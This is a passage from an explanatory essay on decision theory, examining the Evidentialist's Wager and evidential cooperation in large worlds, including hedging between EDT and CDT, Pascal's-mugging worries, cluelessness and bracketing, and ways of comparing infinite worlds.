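|---|---|
| 5% | 116 |
| 1% | 1,025 |
| 0.1% | about 11,250 |
| One in a million | about 11.4 million |

MacAskill and colleagues think these numbers are modest. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives, and many of those people may reason as the agent does. Like ECL, the argument works only for someone who cares what happens far away.

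The same sum works for the reformer. In the earlier notation, she gives up c to provide b, her choice moves S like-valued agents and O others, and p is her credence in EDT. Helping the stranger has the higher meta expected value when

p × (O × b − S × c) > c.

In the example with b = 3 and c = 1, the world of about 100,000 agents had S = 2,000 and O = 900, so she needs a credence in EDT above 1 in 700. In a world a thousand times larger, 1 in 700,000 is enough. Under EDT alone, enlarging the world stopped mattering once her own sacrifice was negligible, but for someone who doubts EDT, each enlargement still lowers the credence she needs. If her links to agents with other values are half as strong, however, the bracket is negative. She should then keep to her own cause under both EDT and CDT, so her credence in EDT doesn't affect the choice.

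### Why hedge at all?

A causalist might answer that a person should follow the correct theory, whatever her doubts. MacAskill and colleagues offer several cases against this. In one, the transparent box is visibly empty and the opaque box may hold a million dollars. Under CDT, taking the empty box as well makes no difference, while under EDT, leaving it is worth $980,000. Even someone with 90% credence in CDT seems to have good reason to leave the empty box. In another case, the opaque box may hold a million doses of the cure and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Many people who would normally take both boxes hesitate to risk a million lives for gum. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which people were more likely to one-box when more was at stake under EDT.

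They also imagine that a book arrives from the year 10,000 with a conclusive proof of the right decision theory, and that reading it costs $5. According to EDT, paying and then one-boxing is worse than one-boxing straight away, and according to CDT, paying and then two-boxing is worse than two-boxing straight away. So buying the book isn't the best choice under either theory, although it seems reckless not to buy it when lives are at stake.

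These cases make hedging attractive, but the formula for M is a decision theory, and she could be unsure about it too. She might give some credence to the rule "follow the theory you find most likely", which forbids hedging. To weigh that rule against the formula, she needs a third theory, which she could also be unsure about, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. They therefore conclude only that if one ought to hedge, one should usually do what EDT recommends.

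### Can the stakes be compared?

Adding V and U makes sense only if both use the same scale. Finding a common scale for moral theories is hard, since nobody knows how many broken promises are as bad as one death. MacAskill and colleagues think it is much easier for decision theories, because a decision theory doesn't determine what an agent values. A life is worth the same to her under either theory, and the theories differ only in the probabilities they use.

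One objection is that this choice of scale guarantees a win for EDT. A similar problem arises between total utilitarians, who want to maximize total welfare, and average utilitarians, who want to maximize welfare per person. If we match their scales in a world of one person, the total view has a billion times as much at stake in a world of a billion people, so it always wins. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale can also favour CDT. In their example, an agent chooses between $10,000 for charity in one box and possibly $20,000 in the other. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the amounts and gives his money to a cause that undoes hers. Under CDT, the twin's choice doesn't affect the stakes, which remain $10,000. Under EDT, her choice is also evidence about his, which halves the stakes from $9,600 to $4,800.

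The example shows that EDT doesn't win by definition. "The Evidentialist's Wager" concedes, though, that such cases are rare, so in a large world the scale will nearly always favour EDT in practice. A causalist can also accept the shared values but reject the calculation. In her view, the lives saved at distant boxes are not a benefit of one-boxing, and multiplying them by a 5% credence in EDT treats a philosophical mistake as if it were a gamble with a small chance of success. The defender answers that she can't be sure it is a mistake. The strength of the wager depends largely on whether uncertainty about what counts as a reason should be treated like uncertainty about facts such as the weather.

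### Agents who do the opposite

Some distant agents might tend to two-box when the decision-maker one-boxes. If they were as numerous as those who tend to match her, the two groups would cancel out. MacAskill and colleagues reply that she would have to be unusual for this to happen, and that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If those who tend to do the opposite outnumbered those who tend to match her, even someone certain of EDT should take both boxes, and the distant agents would still determine what she should do. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, also appeals to induction. The decision-maker knows at least one agent who reasons exactly as she does, herself, and probably several who reason in roughly the same way.

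Evil twins are harder to dismiss, because they reason as she does but want the opposite. An exact balance between friendly and hostile twins is unlikely, but if she has no idea which side is larger, the gains and losses she expects still cancel. Suppose that friendly twins either outnumber hostile ones by 10,000 or are outnumbered by 10,000. If both are equally likely, the expected surplus is zero and the stakes under EDT fall back to 8.8 lives. But if a friendly majority is even 51% likely, she should expect a surplus of 200 friendly twins. At one percentage point each, they triple the stakes, more than enough for someone with 5% credence in EDT. The wager therefore requires her to think a friendly majority only slightly more likely than a hostile one, but she must have some reason to think so.

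DiGiovanni's suspicion that agents are mostly linked to others who share their values would provide such a reason. It supports the wager at the medicine boxes, because like-minded agents who save lives add to the good that the person making the wager hopes for. But it undermines ECL, because the reformer's cause suffers when like-minded agents neglect it to promote art.

### Is it a Pascal's mugging?

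If there are 10¹⁶ linked agents, and one-boxing is evidence that each is one percentage point more likely to one-box, a credence in EDT of about one in a quadrillion would be enough to justify one-boxing. At that point the wager resembles Pascal's mugging.

A defender can say that nobody should be that confident in CDT. Nearly a third of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 favoured one-boxing, so a credence of 5% or 10% in some theory that recommends it is not extreme. People insure their houses against much less likely events. The charge does seem fair against someone who puts the chance that such a theory is right at one in a quadrillion. Oesterheld's box of a million balls doesn't answer it, because EDT is either right for every agent or wrong for every agent.

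Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that anyone who refuses to bet on tiny chances must, among other things, let her ranking of two options depend on remote events that neither option affects, including events in ancient Egypt. If this is right, every consistent policy has some unwelcome result, which makes the wager harder to reject on principle. Acting on a one in a quadrillion chance remains just as uncomfortable.

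For someone who already accepts EDT, however, a large world can make a risky option almost certain to do more good than a safe one. Suppose she can rescue one person for certain, or spin a roulette wheel that rescues 38 people if the ball lands on one particular number out of 37. A cautious person may prefer the certain rescue. But suppose a million other agents with similar wheels will all choose as she does. If they choose the certain rescue, they save a million people. If they spin, they almost certainly save more, about 1,027,000, give or take 6,000. Wilkinson concludes that with infinitely many linked agents, EDT rules out caution about risk in moral decisions. He notes that anyone who finds this implausible can treat it as an argument against EDT.

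As with the balls, the wheels have to be independent. The risk remains if the gamble depends on a question that has the same answer everywhere, such as whether a simple kind of creature can suffer.

### Cluelessness

The reformer may not even know whether her influence is good or bad, though the discussion so far has assumed that she does. Her choice could be evidence about an enormous variety of minds in situations she can't imagine, and the combined effect could be good or bad.

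Philosophers have discussed a causal version of this problem for some time. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which eventually changes which children they conceive, and those children's lives will matter far more than one safe crossing. The unforeseen effects probably won't cancel out. If we add up n independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n. For a million effects, it is around 1,000.

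Greaves thinks we can still act sensibly in such a case. We have no more reason to expect the better children if we help than if we walk on, so the unforeseen effects contribute nothing to the expected value of helping. This relies on a principle of indifference, which philosophers distrust because it gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, a book of unknown colour has a 50% chance of being red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a smaller chance if we list the colours. Greaves considers the principle safe for cases like the old lady. She distinguishes these from "complex" cluelessness, where we have reasons pointing both ways and no good way to weigh them.

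Many of the reformer's effects are like the old lady's. If a mind is so strange that the reformer can't guess how it is linked to hers, she has no reason to expect the link to be good rather than bad. But for other effects, she has reasons to expect good and reasons to expect harm. Agents who join the compromise may relieve misery, but they may also help a third party whose values she finds appalling, or try to help her and get her values slightly wrong.

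Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, represent this kind of doubt by a range of probabilities rather than a single one. In their example, a donor can pay for malaria nets or grant a sick child's wish. The nets save a child, which is worth 10, and the wish is worth 1. Saving lives might also hasten the depletion of resources. The outcome for future people is worth −100 if resources are depleted early and 50 if they are not. The chance of early depletion is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but if she pays for nets, she can say only that it is between 30% and 80%. Granting the wish then has an expected value of 6, and paying for nets has one anywhere from −60 to 15. Neither option is better on every probability in the range, so neither is better overall, although the nets are clearly better if only the two children are counted.

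The wager extends the problem to people who doubt EDT. Suppose an act does good worth 10 by ordinary causation, and that under EDT its total value is somewhere between −1,000 and 2,000. Someone with 5% credence in EDT should value the act somewhere between −40.5 and 109.5, so she can no longer tell whether it is worth doing, as she could before she accepted the wager.

Defenders of ECL reply that this objection is not specific to cooperating. If evidential influence matters and the world is large, every act, including a donation to improve the lives of farm animals, has unknown effects of this sort, and ignoring them does not remove them.

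That is true, but it shows only that other plans face the same difficulty, not that ECL overcomes it. The reformer also has a special need to know whether the distant effects are good or bad on balance, because they are her whole reason for helping the stranger. Someone who improves a farm because the animals in front of her are suffering still has that reason if she sets the distant effects aside. Kollin and colleagues develop this idea as "bracketing". Roughly, an agent ignores the beneficiaries about whom she is clueless and does what is best for the rest. The donor would buy nets. If the reformer is clueless about everyone beyond her causal reach, she would relieve the misery nearby.

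Bracketing also has drawbacks. It can rank option A above B, B above C and C above A, and one version sometimes recommends an option that is worse whatever the facts are. The reformer may also be less clueless than the critics suppose. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes the claim that we have not reached a conclusion yet from the claim that nobody could reach a reasonable one, however carefully they investigated. Examples of hard questions support only the first claim. For ECL, this distinction helps most with questions that research could narrow down, such as how far reasoning converges, and less with the values of minds we will never meet.

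### Infinitely many copies

If the universe is infinite and varied enough, it contains infinitely many exact copies of any agent. This is a problem for ECL because it threatens to make every choice pointless. Suppose an agent and all her copies can each gain either one dollar or two, and she cares about the total. By ordinary arithmetic with infinite quantities, two dollars each is no better than one, because both totals are infinite. We can even pair off the dollars in the two cases with none left over, just as we can pair the even numbers with all the whole numbers.

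Causalists have a similar problem, since saving a life adds a finite amount to an infinite total and so leaves the total unchanged. But ECL is particularly vulnerable to this problem because its argument starts from the premise that the world is very large. There are several ways to compare outcomes so that saving a life still makes a difference.

*Expanding regions.* A principle Wilkinson calls Expansionism compares two worlds by the value inside a sphere that grows around some point. If one world eventually has more value inside the sphere, and still does at every larger size and from every starting point, it is the better world. A sphere containing n copies holds n dollars if each copy gets one dollar and 2n if each gets two, so two dollars each is better. MacAskill and colleagues apply a similar principle to the medicine boxes. As the sphere grows, the number of lives at stake under EDT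 increases without limit, while under CDT it remains one, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough for its recommendation to prevail. The argument doesn't require certainty that the universe is infinite either, because a sum that grows without limit still does so when multiplied by a small probability. The charge of Pascal's mugging applies here too, in an extreme form.

The main drawback of expansionism is that it makes location matter. Suppose infinitely many people gain a dose of medicine and infinitely many others lose one. If the gainers are packed twice as densely as the losers, the result inside the growing sphere is an improvement. If the same people are rearranged so that the losers are denser, the result is a loss, although everyone is exactly as well off as before. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, according to which two worlds are equally good if they contain the same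 people and each is equally well off in both. MacAskill and colleagues note that keeping the Pareto principle also has a serious drawback. Amanda Askell showed in 2018 that, together with other plausible assumptions, it makes a great many infinite worlds impossible to compare. Expansionism also leaves some options impossible to compare. If two gambles have the same expected value, the difference between them inside the sphere usually keeps crossing zero as the sphere grows, so under expansionism neither is better and they aren't equal.

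*Description length.* Another approach, UDASSA, comes mainly from online discussions. It gives each observer a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that picks that observer out. A copy that takes ten more bits to locate counts for 1/1,024 as much. The weights of all the copies add up to a finite number W, so giving each copy one dollar is worth W and giving each two dollars is worth 2W. The finite total also limits the wager, because the other copies can outweigh the agent only by a finite factor.

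Weighting people's welfare by the length of the shortest program that describes them gives less weight to people who are hard to describe, even though that difficulty seems morally irrelevant. The weights also depend on the programming language, and the agent can only guess at them because no general method can find the shortest program.

The hyperreal numbers extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones that obey the usual rules of arithmetic. If ω represents one dollar for every copy, then two dollars for every copy is 2ω, and the difference is ω, not zero. Hyperreals can also be multiplied by probabilities, so the formula for M still works. But 5% of ω and a quadrillionth of ω are both greater than any finite number, so even a tiny credence again determines the choice.

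The method also requires arbitrary choices. To assign a world a number, we list its locations and keep a running total of their values. If the values alternate between +1 and −1, the total alternates between 1 and 0, and whether the world is worth 1 or 0 depends on a technical choice that no fact about the world determines. Listing the locations in a different order can also change the answer.

A causalist can avoid some of this by comparing only what her act would cause. If one choice would produce one dollar and the other two, she can compare them regardless of what else the universe contains. This works as long as her effects are finite, but a defender of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) can't use it, because it leaves out every agent beyond the chooser's causal reach.
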